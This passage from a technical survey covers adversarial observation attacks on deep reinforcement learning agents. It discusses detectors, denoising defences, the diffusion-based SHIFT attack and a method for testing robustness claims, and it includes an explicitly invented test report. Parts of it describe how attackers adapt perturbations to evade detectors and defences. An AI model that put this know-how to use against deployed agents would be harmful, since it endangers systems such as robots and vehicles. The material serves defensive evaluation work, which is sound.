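If J were linear in that direction, L would be zero. A negative L means that J rose less than predicted, so the surface curves downwards. L is usually negative and varies little on clean observations, but it is higher on attacked ones.

To calibrate the test, the developer plays the game without an attack and records the mean and standard deviation of L. During play, the test raises an alarm if L is more than t standard deviations above or below that mean. The developer sets t by choosing how many clean observations may trigger an alarm. Calibration requires no attacked examples, and each check requires one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy.

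Suppose the clean mean is −0.032, the standard deviation is 0.008 and t is 3. The agent gives its top action a probability of 0.90, so J is 0.105. The gradient predicts that the step will raise J by 0.050, to 0.155, but the actual value is 0.125, so L is −0.030, well within the normal range. If the actual value were 0.157, L would be 0.002. That is 4.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the test would raise an alarm.

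The table gives the percentage of altered observations that the test caught in seven Atari games, with t set so that 1% of clean observations cause an alarm. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change with a small L2 size, and the elastic-net attack, as before, looks for a sparser one:

| Game | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic-net | Carlini-Wagner, adapted to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 99.7 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 65.0 |
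| RoadRunner | 100 | 98.8 | 94.3 | 84.9 |
| Alien | 100 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 44.5 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 38.1 |
| Boxing | 99.4 | 85.6 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| Pong | 100 | 85.0 | 73.6 | 71.2 |
| Robotank | 99.9 | 71.3 | 81.5 | 65.7 |

An older detector for image classifiers caught at most 21% of the elastic-net changes. The curvature test caught fewer elastic-net changes than Carlini-Wagner changes in six of the seven games. This suggests that sparser changes are harder for it to catch, although the elastic-net attack can still alter any number of pixels. An attacker who knows about the test can lower its detection rate to between 38% and 85% (last column). A different adaptive attack, tried on six of the games, lowered it only to between 86% and 99%.

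The theory behind the test is weaker for few-pixel attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen assume that the attacker minimises a loss plus a penalty for distance from the original observation:

f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s),

where J(s, τ) is low when the agent's action probabilities match a wrong target τ. Their proposition requires a smooth, convex penalty D whose own curvature never exceeds some constant c. At a local minimum, f can't curve downwards in any direction. D contributes at most c, so J can't curve downwards by more than c. A clean observation has no such limit, which is why the two should differ.

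For each pixel, a penalty that counts changed pixels jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and then stays flat however far the pixel moves, so no constant c bounds its curvature. When the attacker pushes a pixel to pure black or white, the attack also stops because the pixel can't go further, not because the loss has levelled out. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect an unusual L after a few-pixel attack. The test might still work, since FGSM doesn't search for a local minimum either and is the easiest attack in the table to catch. A developer can find out by calibrating the test on clean games and then running Sparse-RS, the random search over pixels, against the agent.

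### Five false alarms a game

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a game of 535 decisions would have about five false alarms. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 220 games without an attack would have none. If an attacker altered six observations and the test caught 69% to 94% of them, as it did with elastic-net changes, there would be four to six correct alarms, so about half of all the alarms in the game would be false.

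To get one false alarm in 100 clean games, a detector would need a per-frame false-alarm rate of about 0.002%. Detection rates measured at a 1% false-alarm rate are of little use for estimating how many attacks it would catch at that stricter threshold.

A developer can use the frame stack to reduce false alarms. An altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so it may set off several alarms in a row. If the agent responds only to three alarms within four decisions, a false-alarm rate of 1% would cause a false response in about one clean game in 500, while a detection rate of 74% per observation would still catch 71% of altered frames. Both figures assume that alarms are independent, but successive observations share three of their four frames, so false alarms probably come in runs, and the developer should count them in real games. The detection rate may also be lower when only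 one of the four frames is altered.

### Detect, then denoise

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* combines a detector with a repair network. Both are autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, and both keep a memory of earlier observations. The detector trains only on clean observations, so it should rebuild them well and altered ones badly. It raises an alarm when any input value differs from its rebuilt version by more than a threshold. The repair network then replaces the observation. It trains on pairs of altered and original observations. The altered ones come from attacks on recorded data, so the robot never has to act under attack during training.

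The tests used five simulated robots whose observations consist of 11 to 376 numbers, not images. The repair worked well in most cases. The strongest attack on Hopper, a one-legged robot, cut a PPO agent's return to 217, and the defence raised it to 2,751. Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their return. The weakest result was for a PPO agent controlling the four-legged Ant, with a return of 1,042 under one attack, compared with 5,538 without one. When the attacker knew about the defence, the change in returns ranged from a 28% fall to a 63% rise.

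The least accurate detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean observations, which would be about 27 false alarms in a game of 535 decisions. These did little harm because the agent kept playing, each time using a rebuilt observation that was usually close to the original.

Using the largest single difference is a good choice against few-pixel attacks. If the autoencoder doesn't reproduce a black pixel turned white, the difference at that pixel is close to 1, but it would almost disappear in an average over 7,056 pixels. However, small objects cause the same problem as in frame prediction. If the autoencoder leaves the ball out of clean frames, those frames also have a large difference at the ball's position, and the developer would have to raise the threshold until it no longer caught a bright pixel.

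### A filter that removes the attack and the ball

The simplest repair needs no training. It is a median filter, the blur described earlier that gives each pixel the middle value of its 3 × 3 block. Take a single white pixel (1) on a black background (0). Every block that includes it has the values

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1

and the fifth of the nine is 0. The white pixel disappears completely, however the attacker chose it.

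Now take a white ball two pixels wide and two pixels high. A 3 × 3 block can contain the whole ball, which gives

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

and the fifth value is still 0. The filter removes the ball as well. In general, a bright shape on a dark background leaves a trace only if some block contains at least five of its pixels:

| White shape on black | Most white pixels in any 3 × 3 block | What remains |
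|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | Nothing |
| Line one pixel wide, any length | 3 | Nothing |
| Ball, 2 × 2 | 4 | Nothing |
| Ball, 2 wide and 3 high | 6 | The middle row, two pixels |
| Ball, 3 × 3 | 9 | Five pixels in a plus shape |

The filter can't distinguish a ball from an attack of the same size, and it can even give the attacker more control. If the attacker puts one white pixel right next to the 2 × 2 ball, two blocks contain five white pixels, and two pixels of the ball reappear. An agent trained with the filter would then see a ball only when the attacker chose to reveal it.

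A median filter is still useful if everything that matters in the image is several pixels wide, as it may be for a robot with a high-resolution camera. The developer can apply the filter before shrinking the image, when the ball covers more pixels. This helps against changes to the camera image, but not against changes to the shrunken frame.

### Four grey levels per pixel

Vector quantization replaces each input value with the nearest of a few stored levels. Luu and colleagues give every pixel its own set of levels. Their method learns these levels from clean observations while the agent trains on the quantized images. They used four levels per pixel in Atari games.

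Suppose a pixel's levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A brightness of 0.32 becomes 0.3. If a dense attack adds 5/255, or about 0.02, the brightness is 0.34 and still becomes 0.3. The attack has an effect only at pixels whose brightness is close to the boundary between two levels.

These are the returns in Freeway under ten-step PGD, where uniform quantization means the same evenly spaced levels for every pixel:

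| Agent | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN with uniform quantization | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| DQN with learned levels | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| RADIAL with learned levels | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

Quantization alone did about as well here as RADIAL, which needs a special training loss. The learned levels did hardly better than uniform ones.

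A full flip passes through, since a pixel that goes from 0.1 to 1.0 moves from the lowest level to the highest. Parts of the background that never change may be an exception. If a pixel is dark in every clean game, its learned levels may all be dark, so a white pixel there would become dark again. However, an unused level could stay at its starting value and let the change through, so the developer should inspect the learned levels. A pixel that the ball sometimes crosses needs a bright level, which the attacker can use.

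Quantization makes few-pixel attacks much easier to check. With four grey levels, an attacker can change a pixel in only three ways that the network can distinguish, instead of 255. For an agent that takes a single frame, there are 21,168 possible one-pixel changes, which take 0.2 seconds to check at 100,000 frames a second. Checking all the two-pixel changes takes about 37 minutes, compared with 187 days at 256 levels. Luu and colleagues didn't try this, but it would make a defence against dense attacks also a practical way to prove that an action withstands one or two changed pixels.

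### Masking the parts that don't matter

An attention module is a part of a network that learns which regions of an image to emphasise. In *BARReL*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) placed one after the first layer of a PPO agent's network. During play, they multiplied that layer's output by the attention map. This suppresses regions with low attention and removes much of a change spread over the whole frame. The maps were useful only if the agent had also trained with attacks on every tenth frame.

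Masking produced small gains against an attacker that didn't know about it. Under PGD with ε = 0.05, about 13/255, the masked agent scored 6.3 in Breakout, compared with 1.5 for the best agent without masking and 96.8 for the same network without an attack. Masking raised the return under attack from 504 to 687 in Ms. Pac-Man, but only from 166.5 to 170 in Space Invaders. It restored the original action in 36% of the successfully attacked frames in Breakout, 22% in Ms. Pac-Man and 3% in Space Invaders.

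This method relies on most of the change falling where the agent doesn't need to look, an assumption that fails for few-pixel attacks. An attacker who can change five pixels would choose the ones that influence the agent most, and in many frames those are probably beside the ball. The attention map is also computed from the altered frame, so a bright pixel in an empty area might draw attention there.

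### Rebuilding frames with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that use one. DMBP rebuilds the current observation from the altered one and the recent history, then passes the result to an ordinary agent. DP-DQN uses a diffusion model to estimate which true states are possible, then uses the pessimistic Q-learning described earlier to prepare for the worst of them.

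DP-DQN and DMBP both work well against dense attacks. DP-DQN scored 29.0 in Freeway under PGD with ε = 15/255. DMBP also repaired several of the changes that Korkmaz had used against robustly trained agents. In Pong, DMBP scored 20 on blurred frames and 17.8 on frames shifted by one pixel, compared with −20 and −21 for SA-DQN.

A diffusion model might be the best of these methods at removing a stray white pixel, because such a pixel is unlikely in a clean frame and doesn't follow from the history. The model can also use the history to restore a ball that a median filter would remove. But it produces the frame it rates most plausible, so it may keep a grey pixel that looks like part of a ball.

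### SHIFT: changing what the image means

Sun and colleagues argue that these defences looked strong because the attacks added noise without changing what the frame showed. PGD with ε = 15/255, for example, covers a street scene in visible noise but leaves every pedestrian in place, so a defence only has to remove the noise. Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to produce a clean-looking frame with different content, such as the same street with a pedestrian removed.

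SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes a detail. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames that the agent has already seen, so the agent sees a consistent sequence of frames that gradually diverges from the real game. The attacker knows the agent's network and its defences, and sees the true frames throughout.

These are average returns over ten games under SHIFT-O, attacking either every frame or at most a quarter of them. An undefended DQN scores 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway when nobody attacks:

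| Agent | Pong, every frame | Pong, a quarter | Freeway, every frame | Freeway, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | 21.8 | 28.0 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

SHIFT-I did more damage to the diffusion defences. With attacks on a quarter of the frames, it cut DP-DQN's score to −21.0 in Pong and 7.4 in Freeway. The agent also keeps receiving invented frames between these attacks, so more than a quarter of the frames it sees are false.

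Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than half holds in Pong but not in Freeway, where SA-DQN, WocaR and both diffusion defences kept more than half of the undefended agent's clean return under SHIFT-O. The attack also took about 0.2 seconds to produce each frame, while an Atari agent at normal speed chooses an action every 0.07 seconds, so the attacker would need faster hardware or a slower target.

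The team also ran two automatic detectors in Freeway that raise an alarm when successive frames differ by an unusual amount. Both caught PGD and two other dense attacks at ε = 15/255, but neither caught SHIFT. The team didn't report false-alarm rates or run the curvature test or visual foresight.

### Can a few pixels change the meaning?

In Pong, SHIFT can move the ball while leaving the rest of the picture looking the same. A few-pixel attacker can do this too, because moving a four-pixel ball takes only eight changes per frame, four to erase it and four to redraw it. Sun and colleagues don't count the pixels SHIFT alters, and its diffusion model may change many others slightly. But the change that matters would take only a few pixels, and an attacker could make it without a diffusion model.

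Whether changing a few pixels can create a believable false scene depends on the game. Removing a car from Freeway or a pedestrian from a camera image requires changing far more than ten pixels. Changing one pixel can't move a four-pixel ball, although that pixel might look like part of one. The one-pixel attack in Breakout therefore probably exploits a flaw in how the network processes images. Repair methods have a better chance against this kind of attack than against a believable false scene.

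When an altered frame is an ordinary picture of the game, no method that looks at only that frame can detect the change. Comparing it with earlier frames helps if the ball jumps, because a model that predicts the next frame would place the ball elsewhere. The comparison helps less if the attacker starts when the ball enters play and draws a believable path from there. Sun and colleagues point out that one true observation exposes the false trajectory created by SHIFT-I. That observation could come from a second camera or another kind of sensor that the attacker can't reach. The score could also expose the false trajectory if the opponent gains a point when the paddle appears to have returned the ball.

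### What to do after an alarm

Acting on a repaired or predicted frame is the least disruptive response to an alarm. It suits a detector with frequent false alarms, because a false alarm does almost no harm if the repair is accurate. Lin and colleagues also tried taking a random action after each alarm, which didn't preserve the agent's score.

Tekgul and Marchal suggest suspending the episode after an alarm if losing would be worse than not finishing. In their Pong test with ε = 0.02, SA-DQN lost 90% to 100% of its games under each of five attacks. An agent that stopped at an alarm lost none, because a suspended game doesn't count as a loss. Stopping at the first alarm would be useless if 1% of clean observations raised an alarm, because more than 99% of clean games would end early.

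A sensible rule is to use the repaired frame after a single alarm and to take stronger action only after several close together. The right action depends on the system. A robot arm can stop, but a car in traffic may be safer if it slows down and hands control to a simpler system that uses radar or another sensor the attacker hasn't tampered with. Attackers can also exploit these responses. If one bright pixel can set off the alarm, an attacker who only wants to stop the robot can do so by triggering alarms, without having to trick it into choosing a bad action.

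## Testing a claim that an agent is robust

A defence is useful only if the agent still earns a good return under the strongest attack the threat model allows. A tester can't measure this worst-case return directly, and the return under the strongest attack tried is only an upper limit on it.

### Before the first attack

The tester starts by writing down the threat model in enough detail for others to repeat the test. For example, the attacker may change up to four pixels in each incoming 84 × 84 frame to any grey level, in at most 5% of frames, and knows the agent's weights and defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for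 every frame meets that standard, but one fixed random pattern doesn't. The tester also has to stay within the threat model's limits, because an attack that changes 30 pixels doesn't refute a claim of robustness to four-pixel changes.

Next, the tester measures the clean return. Many games are enough to test a claim about one agent, but testing a claim about a training method also requires several agents trained from different random seeds. If the returns of single games have a standard deviation of 100 points, the average of 50 games has a standard error of about 14. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 20, so a 20-point gap could easily be luck.

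The next test is a random-pixel control. For dense attacks on a simulated robot, Schott and colleagues included a baseline that changes the observation in a random direction by a set L2 size. The few-pixel equivalent sets each of k random pixels to black or white, in the same frames that the real attack would alter. One random draw per frame measures how well the agent tolerates faults. Trying 10,000 draws and keeping the worst is a search, which the 2019 guide recommends as a check on other attacks. The two can give very different results. If one in 1,000 random changes alters the agent's action, a single draw will rarely alter it, but 10,000 draws will almost certainly include one that does.

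### The main sweep

The tester now raises the pixel budget through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20, and the frame budget through, say, 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%, which makes 20 combinations. At 10,000 queries per attacked frame and 100,000 queries a second, attacking all 535 decisions in a game takes about 54 seconds. Playing 100 games at each combination would take up to 9.7 hours per search method.

Each combination needs at least one gradient-based search, such as GRS, and one query-based search, such as Sparse-RS, because even a strong search misses changes that others find. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with the older pair of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on 2,000 test images, using a classifier trained on few-pixel changes. GRS fooled the classifier on 100 images where the pair failed, and failed on 33 where the pair succeeded. The tester should run both kinds of search on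 each attacked frame and use the more harmful result.

One GRS step takes about as much computation as three Sparse-RS queries, so running both attacks for the same number of steps gives GRS more computation. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing attacks by running time. They also distinguish attackers who see all of a model's scores from those who see only the top few or only the final choice. Someone watching a robot usually sees only its actions, so a test that uses all the Q-values assumes a better-informed attacker.

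The tester then keeps doubling the search effort until the damage levels off. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), an image classifier under PGD attack got 48.7% of images right after 5 attack steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. A test that stopped at 5 steps would have overstated the classifier's robustness by more than six percentage points. Levelling off shows only that more of the same search won't help, which is another reason to run a different one.

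### Attacking the defence as well

The final step is to attack the whole system, including any filter, detector or added noise. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, show how much this can matter. Their agent, S-DQN, makes many noisy copies of each observation, cleans each with a repair network and takes the action that wins the most votes. They attacked it with ordinary PGD and with a version that includes the noise and the repair network when it computes the change. Both were dense attacks with ε = 0.05, about 13/255:

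| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The agent seems almost unharmed in Freeway under ordinary PGD. The learned attack PA-AD cut the agent's return in that game to 19.8 without being adapted, so a stronger standard attack would have exposed part of the weakness.

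Random defences need care because a pixel change that works with one sample of noise may fail with the next. The tester should first fix the noise and check that the attack succeeds, then restore the randomness and average over many samples. Kumar and colleagues averaged over 128 samples when they attacked their smoothed agents, but their attacks lowered the return much less than their certificate allows. The true worst case lies between the attacked return and the certified one, so a report should give both.

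Quantization causes a different problem, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tester can run the real quantizer in the forward pass and then, when computing the gradient, treat it as if it left the image unchanged. Sparse-RS doesn't need this adjustment because it doesn't use gradients.

If the system has a detector, the measured return must include the rewards the agent receives after an alarm. The threat model also has to state whether forcing a robot to stop counts as a success for the attacker.

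### Changed actions and lost return

Counting changed actions takes less computation than playing full games, but it can understate or overstate the damage an attack does. The one-pixel attack on the Breakout DQN could affect at most 4.5% of decisions, yet it removed 94% of the return. In Pong, by contrast, some changed actions have no effect. Moving the paddle with the fire button pressed counts as a different action from moving it without, although the paddle moves the same way.

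The share of actions with a certificate has the same flaw. In Pong, Oikarinen and colleagues certified all of the SA-DQN agent's actions at ε = 1/255, but only 89.4% of the RADIAL agent's. Yet a PGD attack at ε = 5/255 defeated SA-DQN and left RADIAL's score unchanged.

An attack that aims only to change the current action may also do far less damage than one that plans ahead. PA-AD, the learned attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, plans ahead by training a "director" to choose how to shift the agent's action probabilities. An "actor" then finds a change to the observation that produces that shift.

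A tester could adapt this director-actor design to attacks that change only a few pixels by using Sparse-RS as the actor. The director would only have to choose which action to make the agent take, from at most 18 in an Atari game. Its reward would be the return the agent loses.

### Greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Greedy worst-case reward (GWC) plays one game as follows:

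1. At each decision, compute a lower and an upper bound on every action's Q-value over all observations within the budget.
2. Keep each action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. These are the actions an attacker might be able to cause.
3. Take the one with the lowest Q-value on the true observation, add the reward and continue.

In the earlier example with three actions, "up" has the highest lower bound, 1.6. "Stay" is also possible because it could reach 2.0, but "down" isn't because it could reach only 0.9. GWC takes "stay", which has the lower Q-value of the two possible actions.

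The computation GWC needs grows in proportion to the length of the game. Following every possible action would require about a million sequences for 20 decisions with two possible actions each. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this full search for the first 80 steps of Freeway, where the agent had to score one point. GWC gave the same result as the full search in every episode at three of the five attack strengths. At the other two, it gave the same result in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the agent's worst-case score in the remaining three.

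A low GWC can cast doubt on a claim of robustness even when the agent has withstood an attack. SA-DQN kept almost all of its return in RoadRunner under PGD at 1/255, but its GWC was 0. The undefended A3C agent that withstood the same attack in Pong had a GWC of −21. Loose bounds may include actions that no attack can cause, so an agent with a low GWC may still be robust. GWC also relies on the network's own Q-values and covers only one step ahead, so it can miss later harm, and a high score doesn't guarantee robustness.

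To cover a pixel budget, GWC needs a different way to find the possible actions, because ordinary interval bounds would let every pixel change. There are three candidates:

- A verifier can rule out an action if its linear lower bound on the top action's lead stays positive after the k largest drops.
- For one pixel and an agent that takes a single frame, a computer can try every change. This takes about 2.7 hours per game at the speed assumed above, or under two minutes if the agent reduces each pixel to four grey levels.
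- Sparse-RS can aim at each action in turn. It may miss some possible actions, but every action it finds is one the attacker can really cause, so the resulting return comes from a working attack.

If the attacker can change only a limited number of frames, the test also needs a rule for choosing which decisions to attack, such as those where the worst action has a much lower Q-value than the best.

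### Signs of a false pass

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that a defence has merely made gradients useless to an attacker. These signs are more useful for rejecting a claim of robustness than for accepting one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a noise-based classifier defence that shows none of five such signs but fails when the attacker averages gradients over the noise.

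A gradient attack that does worse than random search is one sign that an agent's robustness may be overstated. When an attack can change only a few pixels, a small gap is normal because gradients poorly predict the effect of changing a pixel completely. With five pixels changed, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier got 8.7% of images right under the better version of Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack, and 6.8% under Sparse-RS, a random search. A large gap is more worrying. With 20 pixels changed, a classifier trained on few-pixel changes got 75.0% right under Sparse-PGD and 35.2% under Sparse-RS.

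Damage should also stay the same or increase as the pixel budget grows. An attacker who may change eight pixels can always change only four, so if the agent's return is clearly higher with eight than with four, the search is failing. The last test should allow every pixel to change, so that the tester can replace the frame with a blank or unrelated one. The agent's return should then fall to what it would earn without seeing the game. If it doesn't, either the altered frames aren't reaching the agent or the agent isn't using them.

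Some reports test a defence only at the ε used in training. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN would pass such a test at 1/255 but fails at 5/255. An agent trained against four changed pixels likewise needs tests at eight and 20 pixels, with at least one search method not used in its training.

A poor agent can keep all of its return under attack, so a table that shows only the share kept can make it look better than a stronger agent. When Oikarinen and colleagues made RADIAL's safety margin too strict, the RoadRunner agent scored 4,870 both without an attack and under attacks of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. They think it had collapsed to a simple policy. The agent trained with the normal margin kept only 54% of its return at 5/255 but still scored almost five times as much as the first.

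If a report states how many queries the attack made, readers can easily tell when there were too few. There are about 100 million ways to turn two pixels of a frame black or white, and 400 queries try at most 0.0004% of them. A good search doesn't need to try them all, but a report provides little evidence of robustness if it gives only one low query limit and doesn't plot damage against the number of queries.

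### RoAd-RL as a starting point

RoAd-RL, the 2026 library by Mohan and colleagues, automates much of the routine work. It works with agents from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of training algorithms, and repeats each test over several attack strengths and fixed random seeds. It reports the average and median return, the average return over the worst episodes, and the area under the curve of return against ε.

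It includes three attacks (FGSM, PGD and JSMA) and seven defences that change observations before they reach the agent:

- clipping to the normal range
- averaging the last three observations
- taking the median of the last five
- adding Gaussian noise
- rounding to 4 bits
- clipping outliers
- replacing suspicious observations with the last clean one

The benchmark ran 115,200 episodes across 192 combinations of six agents, four attack settings (one without an attack) and eight defence settings (one without a defence). Averaging was the most reliable defence in LunarLander, where a SAC agent under PGD kept 75% of its clean return with averaging and 59% without it. Several defences did more harm than the attacks. In the driving simulator, an undefended SAC agent lost nothing under PGD, but averaging cut its return to 53% of normal and the detector cut it to 17%.

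Some of Mohan and colleagues' results show the warning signs above. Under attack, the LunarLander PPO agent scored 28% to 47% above its clean return, which they attribute to poor training. In the driving simulator, the PPO agent kept exactly 100.0% of its return in all 21 reported combinations of attack and defence. A result this uniform should be checked with the blank-observation test, although they describe the simulator as largely robust to attacks.

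FGSM also did more harm than PGD to the LunarLander DQN. By default, PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so it changes an input by the full ε only if every step moves that input in the same direction, whereas FGSM does so in one step. Larger steps might make PGD the more harmful attack.

To test few-pixel attacks on images, a developer would have to add a search such as Sparse-RS, which the library's design allows. The attack code receives the agent but not the defence, so the built-in attacks don't adapt to the filters, and the returns for defended agents are probably too high.

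### An invented test report

The numbers below are invented. A team trained Agent A against dense changes and Agent B against few-pixel changes, with five training runs each. The few-pixel attacks could alter every frame, and each average has a standard error of about 10 points:

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | 360 |
| Dense, ε = 1/255 | 392 | 300 |
| Dense, ε = 3/255 | 340 | 90 |
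| 4 random pixels | 394 | 357 |
| 1 pixel, worst of two searches | 310 | 352 |
| 2 pixels | 190 | 345 |
| 4 pixels | 60 | 320 |
| 8 pixels | 15 | 210 |
| 20 pixels | 5 | 40 |
| Actions changed by the 4-pixel attack | 9% | 14% |

At four pixels, Agent B's return was 345 with 1,000 queries per frame, 320 with 10,000 and 319 with 20,000.

| Claim | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|
| "Agent A is more robust." | Only against dense changes |
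| "Agent B resists few-pixel attacks better." | Yes, at every pixel budget tested |
| "Agent B withstands four pixels." | Partly: it lost 11% of its return to these two searches, and more queries hardly helped |
| "Four faulty pixels would ruin Agent A." | No: random pixels cost it 6 points and chosen ones 340 |
| "Agent A is safer because fewer of its actions change." | No: it lost far more return |
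| "No four-pixel change can do serious harm to Agent B." | No: that needs a certificate |

The choice between the agents also depends on how often attacks happen. If a four-pixel attack occurs in a share p of games, Agent A earns 400 − 340p on average and Agent B earns 360 − 40p. Agent B has the higher average only if more than about 13% of games are attacked. An operator who can't tolerate a single ruined game might still choose Agent B, but would need to see the worst games as well as the averages.
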